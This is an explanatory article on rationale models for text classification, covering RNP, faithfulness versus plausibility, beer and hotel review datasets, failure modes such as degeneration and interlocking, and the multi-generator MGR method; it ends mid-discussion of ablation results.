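# Multi-generator rationale models: training several explanation generators with one predictor

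## What is a rationale model, and how are its explanations judged?

A rationale model is a text classifier that first selects a few words of a text and then classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation of the result. Rationale models address a general problem with neural networks, which can classify text accurately while giving almost no indication of the reasons. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design on which most later work builds, known as RNP after the paper's title.

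Much of the research uses reviews of beers and hotels. An invented review, in the style of the beer-rating website BeerAdvocate, can stand for the rest:

> Murky brown colour, with a thin head. Lovely fresh citrus smell. Taste is crisp and bright.

Suppose the task is to decide whether the reviewer liked the smell. The correct label is positive, and a person asked why would point to "lovely fresh citrus smell". The models treat each word and punctuation mark as a token. This review has 20 tokens, four of which make up the reason.

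### How RNP works

RNP has two neural networks, a generator that selects the rationale and a predictor that outputs the label. The model represents the review as a sequence X = [x₁, …, x₂₀], with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The generator takes the whole sequence and outputs a selection probability for each token, perhaps 0.9 for "citrus", 0.6 for "crisp" and 0.02 for the comma. A random draw turns each probability into a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop), and the 20 results form the mask M.

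A plain yes-or-no draw would block the training signal from passing back from the predictor to the generator. Lei and colleagues worked around this by sampling several masks and using them to estimate how the generator should change. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead used the Gumbel-softmax in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, and it has since become the usual choice. The Gumbel-softmax, described by Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, is a smooth approximation to a random choice between fixed options.

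The rationale is the product of the mask and the text, token by token:

Z = M ⊙ X = [m₁x₁, …, m₂₀x₂₀]

Kept tokens pass through unchanged, while each dropped token becomes a row of zeros. If the draw keeps "citrus smell" and "crisp", the predictor receives only those three tokens from the review. It then outputs a probability for each label, say 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative.

The training data contain reviews and labels but no marked words, so the generator has to find useful words without examples of them. Both networks adjust their parameters, θ_G and θ_P, to reduce one shared loss:

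min over θ_G, θ_P of Σ H(Y, f_P(f_G(X)))

Here f_G(X) is the rationale Z, f_P is the predictor, Y is the correct label, and the sum runs over all training reviews. H is the cross-entropy, which in this setting is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. If the generator had kept only "with a thin", the predictor could do little better than guess, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The generator thus lowers the loss by selecting words from which the predictor can work out the label. Lei and colleagues originally used the squared error because their labels were ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Later papers mostly convert the ratings into positive and negative labels and use cross-entropy.

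On this loss alone the generator could simply keep the whole review. A penalty on the mask prevents that:

Ω(M) = λ₁·|‖M‖/l − s| + λ₂·Σ|m_t − m_(t−1)|

In the first term, ‖M‖ is the number of kept tokens, l is the length of the text, and s is the target share of tokens to keep, which the researchers choose in advance. With s at 0.2, keeping three of 20 tokens misses the target by 0.05. The second term counts how often the mask switches between dropping and keeping. "Citrus smell" and "crisp" are separated in the text, so selecting them causes four switches. Selecting the phrase "fresh citrus smell" causes only two, so this term favours phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts relative to the cross-entropy.

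The target share was a later addition. Lei and colleagues applied a fixed penalty for every selected token, so the final length depended on the balance between that penalty and the prediction loss. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, instead penalized departures from a target share to control the length more precisely. The control is still approximate because the penalty discourages other lengths but doesn't forbid them.

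Many other methods explain a classifier only after its training has finished. *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), describes two common kinds. Gradient methods calculate how a small change to each input would alter the output. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. In both cases, the classifier reads all 20 tokens of the beer review, and a separate calculation then estimates which of them mattered, which can be wrong. In RNP, the generator first selects tokens, and the predictor receives only those.

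### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. The field still uses the definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), in which plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, an ordinary classifier might read a whole beer review and call the smell good because of the words "crisp and bright", which describe the taste. A second program, trained on examples of human explanations, then highlights "lovely fresh citrus smell". Readers would find the highlight convincing, but it would reveal nothing about how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant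 will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning, that may be the worst outcome.

A rationale can also be faithful without being convincing. Suppose a generator keeps only a full stop from every review that praises the smell and only a comma from every review that criticises it. The predictor can then give the right label every time. The full stop is a faithful rationale because the predictor had nothing else to go on, but nobody would accept it as a reason. Chang and colleagues used a code like this to illustrate what the field calls degeneration. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, chosen for its clarity, in which RNP selected only "." from a review and correctly predicted a positive score for the beer's appearance.

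Most failures are less clear-cut than that. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a reviewer who compared a cloudy yellow beer to swamp water and called it "pretty gross". RNP selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two occurrences of "no". Some of these words describe the beer's appearance, but RNP left out "pretty gross", the plainest statement of the reviewer's opinion.

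Faithfulness and plausibility require different evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how a model reasoned would not need the explanation. Agreement with human markings is therefore evidence only of plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make good decisions by learning to trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning.

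They also warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because of its design, and would test RNP in the same way as any other method. They think these tests should measure how faithful an explanation is, since every explanation simplifies and none would meet a strict standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the definitions and the idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

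### The reviews and the people who marked them

To measure plausibility, researchers need texts in which people have marked the parts that justify the label. Most such texts in this field come from two collections.

McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered about 1.59 million reviews from BeerAdvocate, where users score a beer for look, smell, feel, taste and overall. Work on rationales generally uses the first three, under the names appearance, aroma and palate. To find out which aspect each sentence discusses, McAuley and colleagues first paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 reviews, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, hardly better than chance. They then recruited two people who could answer questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews and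 agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93 (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

These experts sorted sentences by topic rather than picking out the words that justify a score. A human rationale in BeerAdvocate is therefore every word in the sentences on the right aspect, including filler. A model that selected only "lovely" from the example would lose credit for leaving out the rest of the phrase, while a model can earn full credit for selecting a sentence that is on the right topic but gives little indication of whether the reviewer was pleased.

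The scores for different aspects have an average correlation of 0.64. A beer that smells good usually tastes good too, so "crisp and bright" helps to predict the score for smell without being the reason for it. Lei and colleagues expected this spurious correlation to interfere with their model, so they selected a subset of reviews in which it is weaker. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its score from the other four and kept the reviews where the prediction was furthest off. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. Researchers now use both the original dataset, called correlated BeerAdvocate, and the subset, called decorrelated BeerAdvocate. The two have different training reviews but the same marked test reviews.

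The second collection, HotelReview, consists of TripAdvisor reviews with scores for location, service and cleanliness. Its markings come from Bao and colleagues, who gave five students 100 positive and 100 negative reviews for each aspect. The students highlighted short, coherent pieces of text that were sufficient to support the label, which is much closer to what a rationale model should produce. They could also reverse a label they thought was wrong, which probably explains why the final counts are not exactly 100 and 100.

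Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MGR*, the main paper on the multi-generator method, list the size of each test set and the average share of a text that people marked:

| Collection | Aspect | Marked reviews (positive / negative) | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate, both versions | Appearance | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| | Aroma | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| | Palate | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
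| HotelReview | Location | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| | Service | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| | Cleanliness | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

The beer test sets are large but unbalanced. Only 13 of the 936 reviews for appearance are negative, so a plausibility score on BeerAdvocate gives almost no information about how well a model explains negative reviews. The hotel test sets are balanced, but each has only 200 reviews.

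### Precision, recall and F1

The usual measure of plausibility compares the selected tokens with the marked ones. In the example, people marked the four tokens of "lovely fresh citrus smell", and the generator selected the three tokens "citrus", "smell" and "crisp". Two tokens appear in both sets.

- Precision is the share of selected tokens that people also marked: 2/3, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of marked tokens that the generator also selected: 2/4, or 0.50.
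- Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57.

The same F1 results from doubling the number of shared tokens and dividing by the selected and marked tokens added together, here 4/7. This form makes it plain that F1 depends on how much the model selects as well as on how well it selects. The share of a text that a model selects is its sparsity, and by a slightly confusing convention a higher figure means more words. Consider a faultless generator for the beer review, one that always takes marked tokens first and adds others only when it runs out:

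| Tokens selected | Sparsity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The generator is equally good at selecting words in every row, but F1 still varies by a third. Real results show the same pattern. On the appearance aspect of correlated BeerAdvocate, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores (in percent) of 65.0, 79.8 and 71.1 for a single method at about 10, 20 and 30% sparsity. People marked 18.5% of those texts, so even a perfect selection could reach only about 74 at the lowest setting and 76 at the highest. On palate, where people marked less, the same method scores best at 10%. A comparison of two models at different sparsities may therefore show only which model selected closer to the amount of text that people marked. Reporting precision alone doesn't solve this, because a model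 can score 100% by selecting one word per review that people are almost certain to have marked.

For this reason, Chang and colleagues compared methods only at similar actual sparsity, within about two percentage points of a common target. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) held all their methods near 15% in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*. At that level, RNP reached an F1 of 66.5 on beer appearance in the decorrelated type of test, while LIME reached 47.7.

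RNP does not always outperform methods that explain an already trained model. Chang and colleagues trained a predictor on full texts, froze it, and then trained generators to select the words that raised its score for a given label. On beer aroma, RNP agreed better with the human markings, with an F1 of 57.3 against 39.8 for the frozen predictor. On Amazon book reviews, RNP scored lower, with 29.5 against 39.8.

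Training a generator and a predictor together therefore does not guarantee that the generator will learn to select sensible words. In multi-generator based rationalization (MGR), Liu and colleagues train several generators, each starting from different random values, with one shared predictor, so that the predictor learns from several selections of words from each text. After training, they keep one generator and discard the others.

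## How does training with a single generator bias the explanations?

RNP's loss rewards the generator for selecting any words from which the predictor can work out the label, whether or not a person would accept them as the reason. The theory behind this is the maximum mutual information criterion, which favours the words that remove the most uncertainty about the label:

maximise I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

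H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty before anyone reads the text. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it is 0.69. H(Y|Z) is the entropy that remains after reading the rationale, and it is 0 if the selected words determine the label. Minimising RNP's loss satisfies the criterion if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) point out in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* that even then the rationale need not be plausible. In practice, training can also stop well short of the best solution.

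### Spurious correlation in the data

The criterion cannot distinguish the reason for a label from something that merely accompanies it. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with the task of predicting a beer's smell score from a review that has one sentence on smell, one on palate and one on the beer overall. Only the smell sentence gives the reason for the score. The overall sentence partly depends on the smell because it sums up the beer. The palate sentence has no direct link with the smell score, but beers that score well on palate tend to score well on smell too.

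Their numerical version treats the label and each sentence as either positive or negative:

- The smell sentence is positive half the time, and the label agrees with it 90% of the time.
- The overall sentence agrees with the label 90% of the time.
- The palate sentence matches the other two sentences when they agree. When they differ, it is positive or negative with equal probability.

Suppose the label is positive. The smell and overall sentences are then both positive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they differ with probability 0.18. The palate sentence is therefore positive with probability 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. Each of the three sentences lowers the label's entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, so the criterion does not favor the smell sentence.

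*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) attributes such links to a common cause. A reputable brand tends to make beer that both tastes and smells good, so praise for the taste suggests a reputable brand, which suggests a good smell.

To test whether RNP relies on such links, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop at the beginning of sentences in IMDB film reviews. The choice of mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. They made the match much rarer in the test reviews. RNP selected the added punctuation in 78% of those reviews, and its accuracy was only 72%. A model they trained to avoid links whose strength varies between the two halves never selected the punctuation and reached 87% accuracy.

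They also trained RNP on 10,000 beer reviews in which the scores for different aspects were especially correlated. With rationales of 20 consecutive tokens, RNP predicted the appearance score correctly for 78% of the validation reviews, but its precision against the human markings was only 13.5%. People marked about 18.5% of the text for this aspect, so random selection would have done slightly better. RNP was therefore systematically favouring the wrong sentences. The training reviews were an extreme selection, and the problem should be weaker in decorrelated BeerAdvocate, although the failures described below can occur even there.

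### Degeneration

Unlike a spurious correlation, degeneration does not require the misleading words to be related to the label in the data. The code of commas and full stops that Chang and colleagues described in 2019 works even if positive and negative reviews contain plenty of both marks, because the generator receives the whole review. It can infer the label from the real reasons, leave them out of the rationale, and encode the label in its choice of punctuation.

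The generator can also encode the label in the position of the words it selects, without relying on particular tokens. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a generator that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor sees rows of zeros in place of the other words, so it can tell where the selected word stood and classify every text correctly. Penalties for length and scattered selections do not prevent this code, because the rationale is a single word.

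Such a code is only as accurate as the generator's own reading of the text, so a generator with better information about the label should be more prone to it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested a generator that received, along with each review, the label predicted by an ordinary classifier that had read the full text. The table compares it with RNP on the appearance of beers, with about 10% of words selected:

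| Model | Accuracy | Precision against human markings |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the full text | 87.6% | – |
| RNP | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| RNP with the predicted label given to the generator | 87.1% | 68.4% |

Giving the generator the predicted label brought accuracy almost up to the level of the full-text classifier, but the explanations became worse. In a second task, where the reviews contained only sentences about appearance, the researchers trained a separate predictor on the words that this generator had left out. It reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the words left out by ordinary RNP. The generator had therefore left much of the real evidence out of the rationale.

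These results also suggest that RNP does not normally degenerate completely, since it could not reach a precision of 86% if its generator encoded the label only through punctuation. Its precision was slightly higher, at 90.1%, when it predicted the original ratings instead of positive and negative labels, perhaps because ratings give the generator more detailed feedback.

A code can also develop gradually. Storek and colleagues describe how each training step pushes the generator towards whatever lowers the current predictor's loss. If the predictor responds to an irrelevant word, the generator will select that word more often. Over many steps, the generator adapts to quirks of the predictor that no reader would notice. The predictor may have some of these quirks from the start, for example from earlier training on other text.

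### Interlocking

Training can also settle on poor words even when better ones would give a lower loss. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose each review has one sentence on smell and one on taste, the smell sentence predicts the label better, and the generator starts by selecting only the taste sentence. The predictor learns to classify taste sentences but not smell sentences. If the generator then selects a smell sentence, the predictor does badly, the loss rises, and training pushes the generator back to taste.

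Yu and colleagues present this as a game, with the following made-up payoffs as an illustration. Each payoff is the negative of the loss, so higher is better. The generator's payoff comes first, and the predictor's is always equal to it because the two networks share one loss.

| | Predictor fits the smell sentence | Predictor fits the taste sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator selects the smell sentence** | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
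| **Generator selects the taste sentence** | −20, −20 | −2, −2 |

The best payoff is −1, when both networks use the smell sentence. If both use the taste sentence, the payoff is −2. It drops to −10 if only the generator switches and to −20 if only the predictor switches. Neither network can gain by switching alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, even though both would gain by switching together.

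The loss shows the same trap. Let π be the probability that the generator selects the smell sentence. The average loss of any fixed predictor is linear in π. In the table, the predictor that fits smell has a loss of 20 − 19π, and the one that fits taste has a loss of 2 + 8π. If these are the only two predictors available, the lowest possible loss is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and then falls to 1 at π = 1. Training reduces the loss in small steps, so a generator that starts near π = 0 stays there.

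Yu and colleagues prove that, with the best predictor for each way of selecting, the loss is always a concave function of the selection probabilities, so its low points lie at the extremes. Concavity allows a trap but does not guarantee one. If a single predictor could achieve a loss of 1 on smell sentences and 2 on taste sentences, the total would be 2 − π, which falls steadily as the generator selects smell sentences more often. But the predictor would have to receive enough sentences of both kinds to reach those losses.

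One experiment deliberately biased the predictor by first training it on only the first sentence of each beer review for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data). RNP was then trained as usual. The first sentence is usually about appearance, while the tasks were aroma and palate. In the test data, the human-annotated rationale was in the first sentence in at most 0.5% of reviews.

| Aspect | Epochs on first sentences | RNP selected the first sentence | F1 | Accuracy |
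|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 14.5% | 61.5 | 82.6% |
| | 15 | 31.2% | 49.3 | 80.4% |
| | 20 | 80.5% | 11.0 | 76.8% |
| Palate | 10 | 63.9% | 5.5 | 77.3% |
| | 15 | 83.1% | 1.3 | 77.1% |
| | 20 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 75.6% |

Without this bad start, RNP reached an F1 of 65.9 on aroma and 51.0 on palate. Accuracy fell much less than F1, so someone monitoring only the predictions could easily miss the failure. The most extreme result, on the palate task with 20 epochs, may have a further cause, because a variant that should not interlock in theory also selected the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews. Yu and colleagues suspect the predictor had become so confident that it almost stopped learning.

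A second experiment separates interlocking from spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues added punctuation to the first sentence of each review, and the punctuation matched the label in 70, 75 or 80% of reviews. The real reasons predicted the label more accurately, so the mutual information criterion would favour them. But on the palate aspect, RNP selected the first sentence in 24% of reviews at the 70% setting and in all reviews at 75% and 80%. The punctuation was easy to learn, and RNP kept relying on it instead of switching to the more predictive text.

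The evidence from ordinary training is milder. On aroma and palate, RNP selected sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs. On palate, it also selected aroma sentences in more than 20% of reviews for six epochs. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of interlocking, but they saw no serious case of it on appearance. The harm from interlocking therefore seems to depend on the aspect and on where training starts.

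### Bias that the generator adds

Suppose a dataset contains no spurious correlations at all. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that the act of selection can still create one. Let T be a pattern that has nothing to do with the label, such as a full stop. In the data,

P(Y | T) = P(Y)

The predictor, however, never receives a random sample of full stops. It receives those selected by one generator g, with its particular parameters, and for these it can happen that

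P(Y | Z = T, g) ≠ P(Y)

A dataset might contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each with both a full stop and a comma, so the presence of a full stop doesn't predict the label. If the generator selects the full stop from 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, and the comma from the rest, 60% of the full-stop rationales have a positive label. The predictor can lower its loss by treating the full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. This rewards the generator for selecting the full stop from more positive reviews, and the positive share of full-stop rationales may rise from 60% to 80%.

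The initial imbalance can come from chance or from training. Each update to the generator depends on both the words it selected and the label of the review, so its later selections also depend on both. This is an example of a statistical effect in which two unrelated things become correlated among cases that share a consequence of both.

If the process runs to its end, it produces the punctuation code described above. Liu and colleagues therefore see generator-added bias as a source of degeneration, and *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* also interprets degeneration as a correlation that arises through the mask. A slight imbalance in an untrained generator is enough to start the process, but a complete code requires a generator that can already identify the label.

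Liu and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on the aroma aspect of decorrelated BeerAdvocate. They removed correct prediction from the generator's goals, leaving only the penalties on the length and scatter of the rationale. The generator then selected about 10% of each review more or less at random. They trained one predictor on these fragments and another on the full reviews, and compared their accuracy on the training data:

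- The predictor trained on the fragments classified about 95% of them correctly, close to what the other predictor achieved with full reviews.
- The predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

The fragments thus contained little of the sentiment that a competent predictor uses, so the first predictor must have relied on something else. Its high accuracy disappeared on validation reviews. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for appearance and palate.

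The 58% may be slightly low as a measure of what the fragments contain, because the second predictor was not trained on fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random 10% of each review reached 65.7% on appearance, still far below 95%.

The experiment shows that a predictor can reach high training accuracy on words that do not contain the reason for the label, so training accuracy is not evidence of a good rationale. It is weaker evidence that the generator added a bias. If this generator tended to select full stops from positive reviews, it should do the same with new reviews, and the predictor should stay accurate on them. The drop in accuracy on validation reviews suggests that the predictor had instead memorised accidental features of the training fragments. Liu and colleagues also attribute the drop to overfitting. The generator also received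 no feedback from the predictor, so the experiment did not test whether a small imbalance grows. The case in which RNP selected only "." from a positive review fits the theory better. So do tests with an attacker, a network trained to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label.

### One generator shows the predictor too little

Interlocking and generator-added bias both depend on the predictor learning only from the words that one generator selects. In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, Liu and colleagues analyze how this distorts the feedback to the generator.

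For a given rationale z, let P(y|z) be the true probability of label y and P̂(y|z) the probability that the predictor gives it. Averaged over many reviews with this rationale, the cross-entropy loss is

H_c = −Σ P(y|z) log P̂(y|z)

where the sum runs over the labels. Adding and subtracting Σ P(y|z) log P(y|z) splits this into two parts:

H_c = −Σ P(y|z) log P(y|z) + Σ P(y|z) log [P(y|z) / P̂(y|z)]

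The first part is the entropy of the label given z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two agree. Averaging over all rationales gives

H_c(Y, Ŷ|Z) = H(Y|Z) + D_KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ P̂(Y|Z))

Here Ŷ is the predictor's output. The generator should minimise H(Y|Z), which depends only on the words. But its feedback is the sum of both terms, and the second term depends on what the predictor has already learned.

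The following invented figures show the consequence. Suppose the predictor has often received "crisp and bright" but never "lovely fresh citrus smell", for which it can only guess:

| Rationale | True probability of a positive label | Predictor's probability | H(Y\|Z) | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crisp and bright" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "lovely fresh citrus smell" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

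The smell phrase is the better rationale, with less than half the remaining entropy, but it gets the higher loss because the predictor has had little training on it. The generator therefore learns to avoid it. With enough training on smell phrases, the predictor could reduce their loss to 0.20, and the generator would then select them instead.

Liu and colleagues think this matters little at the start of training, because the generator's selections are still varied, the predictor is about equally inaccurate on all of them, and the differences in loss come mainly from H(Y|Z). The problem starts when the generator finds words that work reasonably well and quickly becomes more likely to select them again.

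When RNP selects about 20% of each review on beer appearance, its selections change less between training iterations (updates of the model) as training proceeds. The rate of change is the number of positions where a batch's masks differ before and after an iteration, divided by the total number of tokens selected in both sets of masks. This rate was high at first but only about 4% after about 100 epochs. For a review of 256 tokens, the maximum length, this means that the generator replaced about two of its 51 selected tokens. The average review is a little over half as long, so the usual change was closer to one token.

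A single update rarely changes a network much, so small differences between neighbouring iterations do not rule out a slow drift over many epochs. But each mask also involves a random draw, and a generator that was still sampling varied masks would produce different ones even without an update. The small differences therefore show that the draws had become almost predictable. By then, the match with human markings had also stopped improving. Accuracy kept rising on the training reviews but not on the validation reviews, the usual sign of overfitting.

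Liu and colleagues also tested how the predictor performs on good but unfamiliar rationales. They trained RNP on the three hotel aspects, froze both networks, and gave the predictor the words that people had marked in the test reviews. In some cases its accuracy was much lower with these words than with the generator's own selections. If the human rationales contain more information about the label, the KL term must be responsible for the lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues only assume that they do, though the assumption is reasonable for the hotel reviews, where the marked words had to be sufficient to support the label.

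They also estimated how sharply the predictor's output can change when its input changes slightly. In RNP this sensitivity grew for much of the training, as expected if the predictor relies on ever smaller details of the same selections. It grew far more slowly when they randomly replaced half of the selected tokens with others from the same review.

Liu and colleagues tested a possible remedy on beer appearance, which was to train the predictor on random selections so that no rationale would be more familiar than another. For 300 epochs, they gave the predictor a random 12.5% of the tokens in each review, with a new draw at every iteration. They then froze the predictor and trained a generator with it for another 300 epochs. The model did not work at all. People marked only about 18% of the text as relevant to appearance, so a random selection of 18 tokens contains about three from the relevant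 sentences. Liu and colleagues conclude that the useful words were lost among the irrelevant ones.

This failure also helps to explain the 95% accuracy in the experiment with random fragments. The two experiments used different aspects and slightly different amounts of text, but the more important difference is probably that only one of them drew new fragments at every iteration. A predictor can memorise a fragment only if it stays much the same from epoch to epoch.

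The predictor therefore needs more varied selections than one settled generator provides. But random selections give it too little to learn from, so they must still favour words that are informative about the label.

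## How are several generators trained with one predictor, and do they stay different?

MGR keeps RNP's design but has several generators that share one predictor. In *MGR*, Liu and colleagues use three, as a compromise between performance and training time.

### The networks and the loss

All n generators have the same architecture, but each has its own parameters, which start at different random values. In the experiments, each generator represents words as 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, pretrained on a large collection of text. A 200-dimensional bidirectional GRU (a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions) processes these vectors, and a linear layer computes the selection probabilities.

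Generator i reads the whole text X and produces a mask Mᵢ and a rationale Zᵢ = Mᵢ ⊙ X. It has no access to the other generators' masks. The predictor classifies the n rationales separately, so it never receives the words of two generators together. The training loss is the average of the n cross-entropies:

min over θ_G1, …, θ_Gn, θ_P of Σ (1/n) Σᵢ H(Y, f_P(f_Gi(X)))

The outer sum runs over the training texts and the inner sum over the generators. With n = 1, this is RNP's loss.

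Each generator also needs the penalty Ω on its mask. Liu and colleagues write the penalty for a single mask and do not give a version for several. The natural extension is to calculate it for each mask and average the results, which gives the following loss for one text:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [H(Y, f_P(Zᵢ)) + Ω(Mᵢ)]

Summing the penalties while averaging the cross-entropies would give the penalties n times as much weight, so values of λ₁ and λ₂ from one implementation may not suit another. Penalizing only the average length would be worse, because three generators could select 10, 20 and 30% of a text and still meet a target of 20%.

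The networks also have different learning rates. Liu and colleagues first find a workable rate η, then train generator i at i·η and the predictor at η/n, where n is the number of generators. With three generators, the generators' rates are η, 2η and 3η, and the predictor's rate is η/3. Slowing the predictor can reduce degeneration by itself, so some of MGR's benefit may not come from the number of generators.

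The paper writes the update as plain gradient descent:

θ_Gi ← θ_Gi − ηᵢ·∇L

Liu and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient according to its recent size, which largely cancels the factor 1/n in the loss. With plain gradient descent and three generators, that factor would cut every generator's step to a third.

### One training step with three generators

Suppose the beer review from earlier has a positive label for smell, the target share is 20%, and η is 0.0001. The selections and probabilities below are invented:

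| Generator | Selected words | Predictor's probability of a positive label | Cross-entropy | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "citrus smell", "crisp" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | "Lovely fresh citrus smell" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | "with a thin head" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0003 |

The step runs as follows:

1. Each generator reads all 20 tokens and draws its own mask.
2. The predictor classifies the three rationales separately. The average cross-entropy is 0.34.
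3. The penalty applies to each mask. Generator 1 misses the target length by 0.05 and switches four times between dropping and keeping. The other two meet the target and switch twice each.
4. The training signal passes back through the predictor. Each generator receives feedback only on its own rationale, while the predictor receives feedback on all three.
5. All four networks update their parameters, the predictor at a rate of about 0.000033.

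The worst of the three rationales affects the predictor most. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the predictor's raw score for the correct label is the predicted probability minus 1, which gives −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. The largest update therefore trains the predictor to treat "with a thin head" as a sign of a good smell. One such update does little harm. If generator 3 selects the phrase equally often from positive and negative reviews, its updates roughly cancel, while those from phrases like "lovely fresh citrus smell" add up.

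The generators influence one another only through the predictor. As generator 2 keeps selecting smell phrases, the predictor gets better at classifying them, and the other generators can then lower their loss by selecting those phrases too. The loss does not directly reward the generators for differing or agreeing.

### Keeping one generator

After training, Liu and colleagues keep only the first generator and the predictor. The finished model has the same structure as RNP and needs no more computation to classify a text. The first generator has the lowest learning rate, although they describe the choice of generator as arbitrary.

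An ordinary ensemble trains several complete models independently, runs all of them on each new text, and combines their outputs, for example by averaging. MGR trains its generators together with one shared predictor and uses only one generator after training. This reduces computation and keeps the explanation shorter. If three rationale models each selected a different 20% of a text, their combined prediction would depend on 60% of it. In MGR, the prediction depends only on the words that the one remaining generator selects.

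This design requires the generators to differ early in training and agree by the end. If they agree too soon, the predictor receives little more variety than it would from one generator, and if they still disagree at the end, the explanation depends on which generator is used. Liu and colleagues state both requirements, but their rule for ending training depends only on prediction accuracy on a separate development set, not on whether the generators agree.

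### Measuring the difference between masks

To compare two generators, Liu and colleagues use the same ratio that measured the change in RNP's masks between iterations, differing positions divided by selected tokens:

difference = ‖Mᵢ − Mⱼ‖ / (‖Mᵢ‖ + ‖Mⱼ‖)

The result is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no token in common. In the example, generator 1 selects three tokens and generator 2 selects four, and two tokens appear in both selections. Their masks differ at three positions, so the difference is 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43. Generator 3 shares no tokens with either of them, so its difference from each is 1. The measure equals 1 minus the F1 between the two masks, where F1 is computed with one generator's selection in place of the human markings.

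Liu and colleagues plotted this difference for every pair of generators over 1,000 training steps, on all three aspects of decorrelated BeerAdvocate. The difference started high and gradually fell to a small value. They conclude that the generators begin with diverse selections and end with the same ones.

The fall in mask differences is good evidence that the generators come to agree, but the high starting values are weaker evidence of useful diversity. Two generators that each select a share s of the tokens at random have an expected difference of about 1 − s. At 18.4% of the text, the share that MGR selected for appearance, this is 0.82, so even untrained generators would differ greatly. Diversity becomes useful later, when the generators have begun to favour informative words but still favour different ones. A single curve of mask differences cannot show how long that period lasts, because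 it does not separate informative choices from random ones.

A small final value also allows some disagreement between generators. If two generators each select 25 tokens, a difference of 0.1 means there are five positions where one keeps the token and the other drops it. Random draws during training could cause part of this disagreement.

### Testing the learning rates and the single generator

Liu and colleagues ran two further tests on decorrelated BeerAdvocate. One replaced the separate learning rates with a single rate. The other compared the first generator with the average result of all the generators. The table gives F1 against the human markings:

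| Aspect | Separate rates, first generator | Separate rates, average of generators | One rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 83.7 | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| Aroma | 76.5 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
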